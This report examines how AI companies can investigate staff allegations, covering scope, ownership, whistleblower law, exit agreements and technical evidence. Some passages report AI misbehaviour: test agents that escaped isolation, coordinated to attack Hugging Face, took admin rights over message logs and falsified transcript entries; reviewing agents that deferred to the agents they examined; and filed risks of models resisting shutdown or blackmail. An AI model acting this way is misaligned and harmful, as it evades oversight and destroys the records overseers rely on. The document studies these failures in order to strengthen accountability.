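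Watkins had also raised her concerns with the auditor. On 20 August she telephoned James Hecker, a former colleague at Andersen who didn't work on the Enron audit. He wrote a memo about the call and passed her concerns to colleagues, including David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit. Her warning therefore reached people with the expertise to understand it, but their firm had approved the accounting. To confirm her concerns, Andersen would have had to find fault with its own work, and the law firm was relying on Andersen's judgment.

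A wider inquiry in August probably wouldn't have saved Enron, because the losses already existed, but the board and investors might have learned the truth some weeks earlier. Like Wirecard, Enron is a single famous failure, so it is good evidence of how an exclusion can defeat an inquiry, but not of how often that happens.

### The WilmerHale review of Sam Altman's removal

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and said he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days under an agreement that replaced most of the directors. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale.

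OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but no full report. It described the subject of the review as the events surrounding the removal of Altman, and of Greg Brockman from the board. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary, the firm found:

- a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board;
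- that the board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners;
- that the board had acted within its discretion, but too quickly and without a full inquiry;
- that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal.

This inquiry drew on far more people and documents than Enron's did. Directors commissioned it, and it examined the chief executive's conduct, among other matters. But those directors had joined the board through the settlement that brought him back, so they had some interest in an outcome that preserved the settlement.

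The questions WilmerHale asked are much harder to judge. The published findings cover why the old board acted and whether it was entitled to, but not whether particular things Altman told the board were true. In May 2024 Helen Toner, a former director, said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes several times. Taylor replied that the review had found safety concerns were not the reason for the dismissal. Both statements could be correct, because a finding about the directors' motives doesn't show whether they had been misinformed.

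A misinformed board is one of the strongest reasons to examine governance. OpenAI did change its governance after the review, announcing new guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, additional board committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Outsiders can't tell which findings led to which changes. WilmerHale may have examined Altman's statements in detail and reported on them privately, so the published record better supports the complaint that too little was disclosed than the complaint that the review was too narrow. A board in this position could publish the questions it gave the investigators and mark each one as answered, unanswered or confidential.

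### The case against widening

The most obvious objection to widening an investigation is cost. If checking each record takes three hours, 20 records take 60 hours and all 120 take 360. Lawyers' interviews and searches of messages can cost far more. But Gomez and colleagues rate routine governance audits as cheaper than model audits, because they need fewer scarce specialists and interfere less with releases. An adversarial investigation will cost more than a routine audit, but reading a year of approval records may still be cheaper than repeating a year of model tests.

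Widening an investigation can delay it, and the delay can do more harm than the added expense. An engineer who reports a false result two weeks before a release needs an answer about that result, and a study of the company's culture won't provide one in time. The company can avoid much of this problem by setting a fixed date for investigators to finish the original allegation, while someone else examines the control that failed on a separate timetable. If neither can finish before the release, managers can rerun the test or postpone the release without waiting to learn who was responsible.

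Widening can also be unfair to the people under investigation. If a researcher is accused of changing one number, strangers may read three years of his messages, and colleagues may assume the worst because the investigation keeps growing. His employer should tell him and any new suspects what they are accused of, and let them answer before it makes a finding. If they might destroy records, it can secure those before telling them.

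Open-ended searches are especially dangerous for whistleblowers. An investigator who reads enough of anyone's messages will probably find a breach of some policy, and a company could use that breach to punish someone who reported a real problem. These searches can extend into employees' private lives, as when OpenAI asked staff to unlock their personal phones during its leak inquiry. Limits on scope protect junior staff as well as executives. A sensible limit would be to require approval from someone outside the investigation before the company disciplines a whistleblower or witness for an unrelated minor breach.

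These objections justify limits on widening, but not Enron's approach of deciding beforehand which answers to accept. They are weakest when investigators want to examine a control, because that intrudes on few people, and strongest when investigators want to search the messages of someone whom no evidence connects to the misconduct.

### A stepwise rule

The steps below adapt the auditors' and prosecutors' standards to an AI company. No law requires these steps, and the time limits are suggestions. At each step, anyone whose conduct is in question should have no part in the decision.

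| Step | Who decides | On what evidence | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the first scope in writing | Head of Compliance | A credible allegation | The reporter, in outline, and internal audit |
| 2. Check more records or a longer period | Lead investigator | One confirmed alteration, or a record that conflicts with its log | Head of Compliance |
| 3. Examine why a control failed | Head of internal audit | A realistic way for the misconduct to happen again, even without proof of guilt | The audit committee, within ten working days |
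| 4. Investigate another person | Whoever oversees the case | A document, log or first-hand account that connects that person to the conduct | The audit committee, and the person once the records are safe |
| 5. Move the case to a new overseer | Outside directors | Credible evidence that a senior manager, or anyone overseeing the case, took part, knew or interfered | The full board except anyone implicated, within two working days |
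| 6. Correct false information | Outside directors | Good reason to believe that a board, evaluator or regulator relied on a false result | Everyone who relied on it, at once |
| 7. Close the case | Whoever oversees it | An answer to each written question, or no reasonable leads left | The reporter, the accused and the audit committee |

The company should preserve more records than it reads. On the day the engineer reports the altered result, the company can save copies of all 120 test records, their logs and the relevant messages, even if the investigation initially covers only one test. Sealed copies have little effect on anyone's privacy, and investigators can't recover deleted logs.

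An investigative step needs stronger evidence when its consequences for individuals are more serious. A conflict between a result and its log justifies checking more results, but an anonymous claim that "the executives must have known" doesn't justify searching the executives' messages. If the reporter adds the date of a meeting at which an executive saw the original result, investigators can check the calendar and the slides, and might then have grounds for step 4 or 5.

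Step 6 shouldn't wait for the end of the investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor's conclusion should lapse automatically when one of its key assumptions no longer holds. If an evaluator approved a model's safeguards based on an altered result, the company should tell them as soon as it has good reason to believe the result was false, even if it doesn't yet know who altered it.

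A refusal to widen also needs a record, so that managers can't quietly end an inquiry as Wirecard's did. An investigator whose request is turned down could take it to the outside directors, who would have to give written reasons within, say, five working days. If the evidence implicates those directors too, nobody inside the company can properly decide, so the case has to go to a public authority or to owners with the power to replace the board. Whether such owners exist depends on who controls the company.

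## What does private ownership change?

A private company has to disclose less to the public than a listed one, and its staff have less federal protection when they report fraud. But listing a company's shares doesn't necessarily let outside investors replace its board. Founders or special bodies control OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, though only OpenAI was still privately owned in December 2026.

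### Who owns each developer

Meta and Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies. SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and listed on Nasdaq on 12 June, according to National Law Review. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

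OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). On 12 September, Berkowitz and Phifer reported that the company was delaying the listing (*OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said OpenAI could be ready to list in 2027 (Perez, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027*, 2026). Because the filing is confidential, outsiders can't read what OpenAI told the SEC about its controls.

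| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Who controls the board |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, listed | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who hold about half of Alphabet's votes |
| Meta | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June | Elon Musk, through shares with extra votes |
| Anthropic | Listed since November | A trust elects four of seven directors; the founders have 50.1% of the vote on the rest |
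| OpenAI | Private | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors |

Anthropic and SpaceX are "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts them from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, whose members must all be independent within a year of the listing.

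Musk's control of SpaceX has no end date. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) wants shares with extra votes to lose those votes within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. SpaceX's shares of this kind keep their extra votes until the holder transfers the shares. Joseph Lucoski, a securities lawyer, told Fortune (2026) that regulators and exchanges would never accept such one-sided terms from a smaller company.

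### Listed and private companies, duty by duty

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 contains most of the duties that matter to a whistleblower at a listed company.

| Duty or right | Listed company | Private company |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint procedure (section 301) | The audit committee must take anonymous complaints about accounting and auditing | No equivalent federal duty, though state AI laws such as SB 53 may require a channel |
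| Employee protection (section 806) | Covers reports of suspected fraud, even to a manager | Usually none |
| Internal controls over the accounts (section 404) | Managers assess them every year, and at larger companies the auditor gives an opinion | Only if investors or lenders ask |
| Public filings | Annual and quarterly reports, and prompt notice of certain events | None in most cases |
| Shareholder suits | Investors can sue as a class over false statements, or on the company's behalf | Suits on the company's behalf, and individual fraud claims |
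| Ban on gagging people who contact the SEC (Rule 21F-17) | Applies | Applies |

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the biggest difference to an individual employee. It protects her if she reports what she reasonably believes is a violation of an SEC rule or securities, mail, wire or bank fraud by her company. Unlike the Dodd-Frank Act, it covers her even if she has told only her supervisor. She has 180 days after the retaliation to complain to the Labor Department, and can win reinstatement and back pay. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court held that she doesn't need to prove that her employer meant to retaliate.

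Suppose an engineer tells her manager that the company has lied to investors about a model's test results, and the company fires her. At Anthropic, she has been able to use section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act since the company registered its shares. She can also use it at xAI, because it covers subsidiaries included in a listed company's consolidated accounts, and SpaceX's accounts include xAI. She can't use it at OpenAI. At Google DeepMind, her chances depend on where she works, because American courts have generally refused to apply section 806 to staff abroad, and much of DeepMind is in London.

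An outside evaluator's staff may also have gained whistleblower protection. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court extended section 806 to employees of a listed company's private contractors. A METR employee who reported a fraud on Anthropic's investors could try to rely on that ruling, although METR might not count as a contractor.

The audit committee's complaint procedure and the auditor's opinion on controls both cover financial reporting. An engineer who reports a skipped safety test isn't making an accounting complaint, so the committee may refer the report elsewhere. Under the SEC's usual transition rules, Anthropic's first annual report as a public company doesn't need an assessment of its financial controls, so the auditor's first opinion on them should come in early 2028.

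### What the filings disclose

Anthropic disclosed far more about safety when it filed to go public than investors usually see. Risks take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, including the risk that models resist shutdown or blackmail people. In a draft that Reuters reviewed, Anthropic conceded that its models may notice when it is testing them, which limits its ability to assess their safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* notes that the same draft gave no figure for spending on safety.

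Securities law requires much more detail about money than about staff complaints. Anthropic's table of contractual obligations was blank in the October filing, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). A week later the company filled it in with $895.4 billion of commitments. No SEC form requires a similar table of how many complaints staff made, how many the company confirmed, or whether those who complained kept their jobs.

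A filing can also leave out facts about the people who run an AI business. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SpaceX's amended June filing did not disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left by late March. An adviser to union pension funds complained to the SEC but had no right to make SpaceX explain the departures.

### Rules that reach private companies

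Private companies sell shares to investors and staff, so securities fraud laws still apply to them. A company that gives its staff more than $10 million of stock in a year must also give them financial statements and describe the risks. It is also a federal crime to retaliate against anyone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence.

SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits any person from impeding someone who wants to tell the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. In September 2023 the SEC applied the rule to Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company. Monolith's separation agreements let departing staff report to the government but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC found that this removed an important incentive to report, and Monolith agreed to pay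 $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

The rule protects only contact with the SEC about securities law, so it would not stop a company from enforcing an agreement against someone who took a safety concern to METR. A penalty the size of Monolith's would also mean little to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although the order itself would be embarrassing.

### Why hard-to-sell shares give an employer power

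AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in equity, which employees earn, or "vest", over several years. An employee who leaves loses any equity that has not vested. At a private company, she may also be unable to sell what she has already earned, because the company usually restricts transfers and lets staff sell only in occasional sales that it organises.

An engineer with $4 million in vested shares and $3 million in unvested shares loses the unvested shares if her company fires her, whether it is listed or private. She can sell her vested shares on the open market if the company is listed, but at a private company she may get nothing for them until it lets her sell. If she holds options, she may have to buy the shares within three months of leaving and pay tax on a gain she can't yet turn into cash.

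A listing removes the employer's control over vested shares, though not all at once. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's staff, other than the founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Most existing holders must wait up to 180 days, or until about mid-May 2027, to sell the rest. Unvested shares remain a reason to keep quiet at any company. Transformer noted that most OpenAI staff work at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if the company fired them.

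### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI went further and made departing employees' vested equity depend on signing an agreement. On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that the agreement barred them from ever criticising the company. Bullock and Arnold say its terms covered even publicly known facts. Staff also could not reveal that the agreement existed, and anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

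The next day Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May, Vox published company documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the entity that handled staff equity, and those papers gave the entity broad power to take equity back or block its sale. His signature doesn't prove he read those passages. The documents also showed that OpenAI had given some departing staff only seven days to sign.

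OpenAI then told former employees in writing that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless those terms were mutual. But OpenAI still controlled share sales, which mattered almost as much, because a former employee who can't sell her shares has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had promised to treat current and former employees alike in future sales.

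In July the Washington Post published a letter in which whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements required staff to waive whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. If so, the award waiver was much like Monolith's. According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. It published its whistleblowing policy that October. The Information confirms that OpenAI has since removed the rule that tied vested equity to non-disparagement.

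A clause that threatens people's equity can silence them without ever being used, so OpenAI's defence that it never took anyone's equity does not show that the clause had no effect. Bullock and Arnold make a similar point about lawsuits, which can deter a whistleblower even if the company would lose. They add that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had let it propose those terms, so another company could try something similar. A statute could prevent this, but according to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, saying they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic did support SB 53.

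### Can the special bodies handle an allegation?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both created bodies meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. These bodies help a whistleblower only if they can receive her allegation, order an investigation and hire an auditor whom managers didn't choose.

| Body | Receive an allegation | Order an investigation | Hire its own auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes, but the company's policy gives staff no route to it | Yes, through the directors it appoints | Yes, as a separate legal entity |
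| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | If Compliance or an evaluator passes it on | It can review safety practices and require changes | Unclear |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Unclear | Indirectly, through the directors it elects | Unclear |
| Public benefit status | No | No | No |
| A listed company's audit committee | Yes, on accounting and auditing | Yes | Yes, at the company's expense |

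The OpenAI Foundation can remove the company's directors, so it is formally the strongest of these bodies. But when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. An allegation against Altman that was escalated from the company's board to the Foundation's would therefore reach mostly the same people. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, and its chair, Zico Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. When OpenAI set up the committee in 2024, it promised to retain outside experts to support the committee's work, which is a weaker commitment than letting the committee choose an auditor and set the auditor's budget.

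At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that they advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk. The Trust can also reportedly request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewer. Such a review would be a good first step in investigating an allegation of false test results, but not one of fraud.

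Accounts of the power of Anthropic's Trust differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls the Trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* says the filing gives it only the power to elect and remove directors, not to dismiss the chief executive directly. Both may be right if the Trust stops decisions through the directors it elects. Outsiders can't check this because the trust agreement is not public, as *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out.

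The Trust's majority on Anthropic's board has also been less secure than it looks. In early October, loops found that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side and gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which he thinks looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board does have a separate safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both elected by the Trust.

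Public benefit status is a legal duty, so there is nobody in it to take a report. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' money against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Those people can't sue to enforce this. Only shareholders can, and at a private company they need at least 2% of the shares. At a listed one, $2 million worth is enough. At Anthropic's offer price, which valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, the difference is enormous:

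2% × $1.1 trillion = $22 billion

A few well-paid engineers could now meet the threshold together. They would probably still lose, because Delaware courts accept how informed and disinterested directors balance competing interests, unless no person of sound judgment would approve the decision.

### Would a listing solve the problem?

If OpenAI went public, its staff would gain section 806 protection, shares they can sell, and an audit committee with a legal duty to take some complaints. These changes would mainly help staff with allegations about money, because securities law exists to protect investors.

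A company can mislead investors only about something material, which the Supreme Court defines as a fact that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. For an event that may never happen, courts weigh its probability against its size. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster that costs society $1 trillion, of which the company would have to pay $20 billion:

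- expected cost to society: $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion
- expected cost to the company: $20 billion ÷ 1,000 = $20 million

For a company worth $1.1 trillion, $20 million is about 0.002% of its value, so an investor could reasonably ignore a risk that everyone else would want to know about. Courts don't decide materiality by arithmetic alone, and a disaster would also hurt the company's reputation, but the gap between the company's loss and the public's would remain. Anthropic has also warned investors about catastrophe in general terms, which would make it harder for them to claim later that the company had hidden the danger.

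Securities law has more force when a company knows of a specific problem and hides it. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Shareholders alleged that an internal memo warned executives that disclosure would attract regulators, and that Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors its risks had not materially changed. An appeals court let part of their lawsuit proceed in 2021, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that says a model might escape when one already has. An engineer's written warning would be evidence of what the company knew.

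Whistleblowers can also report a company for misleading its investors. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, complained to the SEC in 2021 that the company had misled investors about harms its own research had found. She had to present harm to users as deception of shareholders, and she could do so because Facebook had made many public statements. If a company has said nothing about a dangerous model, its engineers have no false statement to report.

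A listing can make it harder for staff to talk to evaluators. An unpublished test result may become inside information if it could move the share price, which gives the company a new reason to restrict what staff disclose. Shareholders may also have little power to follow up. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and Texas lets listed companies require an investor to hold up to 3% of the shares before suing on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's offer price, a 3% stake would be worth about $53 billion. Being listed also did not prevent fraud at Enron or Wirecard.

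OpenAI could adopt the most useful of these rules while it is still private. It could give its Safety and Security Committee an audit committee's powers to take anonymous complaints and hire its own advisers. Anthropic could do the same for its safety and risk committee. Both companies could also promise in employees' contracts that reporting to the committee will never affect their vested shares or their right to sell them.

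## How does technical opacity limit an investigation?

An investigator can usually find out who wrote a report and who read it, even at a company whose technology few outsiders understand. It is much harder to prove that a model was dangerous, or that a manager who called it safe didn't believe it, because nobody can fully explain the models' behaviour, records are incomplete or too long to read, and companies keep designs secret even from most of their own staff.

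### What opacity does to proof

Developers train a model on data instead of writing its rules line by line, so they can't look up the reason for a particular answer. They learn what it can do by testing it, and a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks an ability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released model can hide what it can do, and that evaluators with limited access may miss dangerous capabilities. Investigators can therefore often prove what executives knew when they approved a release more easily than they can prove how dangerous the model was.

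Long records make it hard to prove that something did not happen, because the unread parts may contain evidence that it did. Missing records are also hard to interpret, because a crash, a routine deletion and a cover-up can all leave the same gap.

Explanations that depend on a secret model design are hard to check. Suppose a manager says he ignored an alarming result because the final model has a different internal design. This may be a good reason, but an investigator who can't see the design has to take his word for it. Even METR's unusually wide access at Anthropic excludes model architecture. OpenAI research vice president Mia Glaese wanted to ensure that outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property, according to the Journal investigation in the Hindustan Times.

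### Did the manager play down a dangerous result?

Suppose a tester alleges that a model completed enough cyberattack tasks to cross the company's danger threshold, but that her manager's report to executives called its abilities limited. An investigator would need these records:

| Record | Who usually controls it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Full test transcripts, including discarded runs | The testing team | What the model did |
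| Model version, safeguards and number of attempts | The testing team and infrastructure engineers | Whether the test was fair |
| A saved copy of the model | Infrastructure engineers | Whether the result can be repeated |
| Drafts of the report and their edit history | The manager, with backups held by IT | Who changed the wording, and when |
| Messages and meeting notes | IT, Security and Legal | What the manager said in private |
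| The threshold and earlier decisions about it | The safety team | Whether he applied the usual rule |
| The release decision | Executives | What they knew and relied on |

The manager's own team controls the most technical records, so someone else should copy them before he learns of the allegation.

Even complete records may not settle the matter, because tests often contain faulty tasks. ExploitGym is the cyber test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face. Its authors estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Now suppose the model in our example completes 24 of 100 tasks, 40 of the others are impossible, and the company's threshold is 30%:

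- counting every task: 24 ÷ 100 = 24%
- leaving out the impossible ones: 24 ÷ 60 = 40%

A manager and a tester can disagree about a model's test results without either of them lying. The manager might count every task and report that the model is below the threshold, while the tester leaves out the impossible tasks and thinks the manager is hiding a dangerous result. They might also disagree about whether a task counts as complete if the model found a shortcut.

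The investigator should therefore ask how the manager chose his figure, as well as whether it was right. It would be evidence of misconduct if he changed the counting rule after seeing the result, used it only when it helped, or told a colleague privately that the model was over the threshold. If he gave the executives both figures and explained his choice, his judgement was probably honest, though it may have been bad. The executives would still need a second opinion on the model.

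### Six days at OpenAI

METR's inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face is probably the best-documented attempt by outsiders to reconstruct an event inside a frontier AI company. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in its cyber tests apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack. Two METR employees and METR contractor Ryan Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying what the agents did and why. They did not investigate staff, but anyone investigating the people responsible would need many of the same records.

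The planned visit was two days long. OpenAI invited the team back twice, and each visit changed what the team could conclude:

| Visit | Evidence | What METR could say |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 transcripts of agents' work, then about 200 more, with the full message records arriving late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time and more answers from staff | A better account, but one that might miss important events |
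| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A nearly complete account of the agents' activity on the main message board |

OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much these transcripts left out, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could at first trace only three of those fifteen to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI later repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

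On the last visit, the team repeated the test with the larger collection of transcripts and traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent, though a few of those matches were likely rather than certain. If 5% of the messages had come from agents outside the collection, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one of them only about 4% of the time. METR therefore had good grounds for saying that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity. Because some transcripts had gaps, METR estimated that they recorded just over 90% of the activity.

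An investigator could examine a misconduct allegation by comparing the company's computing records with the test results it hands over. If the records list 100 runs of a safety test and the company hands over only the favourable results, it would have to explain the missing ones.

In the larger collection, the team also found that agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts, which it had missed earlier. The falsifications were all small experiments. If METR had published after its second visit, it would not have reported them. The team found no sign that agents had rewritten their past records, but it could not rule that out.

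OpenAI had also erased some evidence before METR arrived. On 6 July, agents' heavy use of an internal system caused an outage, and OpenAI replaced the system with a fresh copy, which wiped the earlier messages. This was an understandable security measure, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that the missing period contained no critical steps. When OpenAI collected the later messages on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages in any important way.

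### Limits on METR's conclusions

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the inquiry, and OpenAI set the dates it would cover, 26 June to 13 July. The scope left out incidents during earlier training, agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and its internal investigation. OpenAI paused a number of tests after the outage, then approved a restart on 7 July, four days before the attack. METR's terms didn't cover who approved the restart or what they knew, which matters for accountability.

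People also disagreed about how much METR should see. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI later dismissed, says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access. On 3 August METR proposed a broader set of records but offered to continue without them if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without them, saying they would take too long to assemble, but later that month it supplied most of what METR wanted. METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

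OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR stood by its findings but admitted that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced how it drafted and redacted the report. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes. METR praised OpenAI's openness and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

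Even with full access, three people could not have read the records in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The three used AI agents for most of the reading, spending about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI gave them. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. They overlooked a large amount of data while preparing one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and tended to accept the explanations of the agents they were reviewing.

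The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR saw no specific case of the model lying in its analysis, but doubted that it would have noticed one. An investigator examining a company's staff should not rely only on that company's AI. She could run a model from another source on the company's premises and check a random sample of its findings by hand, but this would take more time and specialist work.

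METR had suggested in July that inquiries might need more than one stage. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expected a full investigation, which would include examining the causes of the behaviour in training, to take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The August inquiry, which was of the narrower kind, gives good evidence of what the agents did but can't settle whether OpenAI's managers were negligent.

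### When the experts work for the accused

The engineers who best understand the test may want to protect an accused manager or their own work, but investigators still need their help. METR questioned nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had assembled the data.

Investigators can take evidence from such people without letting them decide the case. An engineer on the accused team can explain what a log entry means, and someone outside the team can check the explanation against a sample of other entries. METR did something similar when it reconstructed the times of agents' actions and tested its method against 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI.

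Independent technical investigators should make the judgement itself. In the dispute over the cyber test, the company could give two outside experts the results without the manager's name or conclusion, and ask each to decide how to count the impossible tasks. If both would have reported 40%, the manager needs to explain his choice, but if they disagree, it is much harder to call his figure dishonest.

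Such experts are scarce, and Brundage and colleagues note that many hold shares in frontier AI companies. They recommend that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit, and that everyone else involved disclose theirs. They would also let recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical questions under an independent lead auditor. This keeps the employees' knowledge available, but the lead auditor must understand enough to challenge them.

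### If four people knew, the reporter is one of four

Suppose only the tester, two colleagues and their manager saw the original cyber result. Even if the tester reports through an anonymous hotline, anyone who learns of the allegation can narrow the source down to four people. The manager can narrow it down to three, because he knows he didn't make the report.

He may also have other clues. If the tester objected to his report in a meeting, he might consider her four times as likely to be the source as either colleague:

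4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 67%

If he is wrong, he may punish a colleague who never reported anything. Anonymity can also weaken the tester's legal position if he retaliates against her, because she will usually need to show that he knew or suspected she made the report.

The investigator can give the source away by asking for the records of a single test. She could instead request the records of every cyber test from the past six months, or begin with a routine audit. If 60 people worked on those tests, the request alone reveals little about who the source is. Reading more records takes longer, though, and the manager may still guess the reason if he remembers altering only one report. Interview questions should not include any detail that only the source could have supplied.

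Workplace monitoring makes it risky for a whistleblower to gather proof herself. Mark MacGann, who leaked internal Uber documents, warned in a webinar that digital and physical surveillance of employees was now so intense that people could no longer carry out suitcases of files as he had, according to the investigative journalists' network GIJN. The access log may reveal the identity of a tester who downloads every transcript of the disputed test. Telling a legally protected recipient where the records are is usually safer than copying them.

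### Preserving evidence and protecting secrets

The easiest remedy is to preserve logs before anyone needs them. A company can copy test results, edit histories and records of agents' actions to storage that neither the testing team nor the AI systems can alter. Each entry needs an exact time, which METR's transcripts lacked. In a 6 October post listed in its *Updates*, METR argued that companies should protect the tools for observing AI systems as security-critical infrastructure, because AIs are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

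Logs also create risks. A complete archive of messages and model outputs would be valuable to a thief, and staff may reasonably object to permanent records of their conversations. The company could delete ordinary logs after a fixed period but suspend deletion when it receives a credible allegation. It should also keep a sealed copy of any model in dispute, even if the model is dangerous and has to be taken offline, because investigators could not repeat the test on a deleted model.

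Charnock and colleagues suggest protecting secret material with temporary accounts, access only to what the investigator's task requires, and records of every file opened. Investigators can also study some of a model's internal workings through a controlled connection without receiving the model itself. Brundage and colleagues add that a secure testing environment should prevent the company from watching or influencing the tests. Otherwise an accused team might learn what investigators suspect.

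These safeguards take time from staff who may already be busy with a release. They also can't rule out an accidental leak. Some newer tools let outsiders run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried one with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Investigators can often avoid having to see confidential technical details by asking a narrower question. If a manager says the final model's design made an alarming result irrelevant, an independent expert could inspect the design on site and report only whether that is true. The company then reveals its design to one person instead of a whole team. But everyone else has to trust that person's answer, so the company and the outside directors should agree on the expert.

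### Third Opinion

An employee may need expert advice before deciding whether to report anything. AIWI, then called OAISIS, launched Third Opinion in December 2024 to help with this, according to its *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024). The service lets people working on frontier AI ask independent experts questions anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

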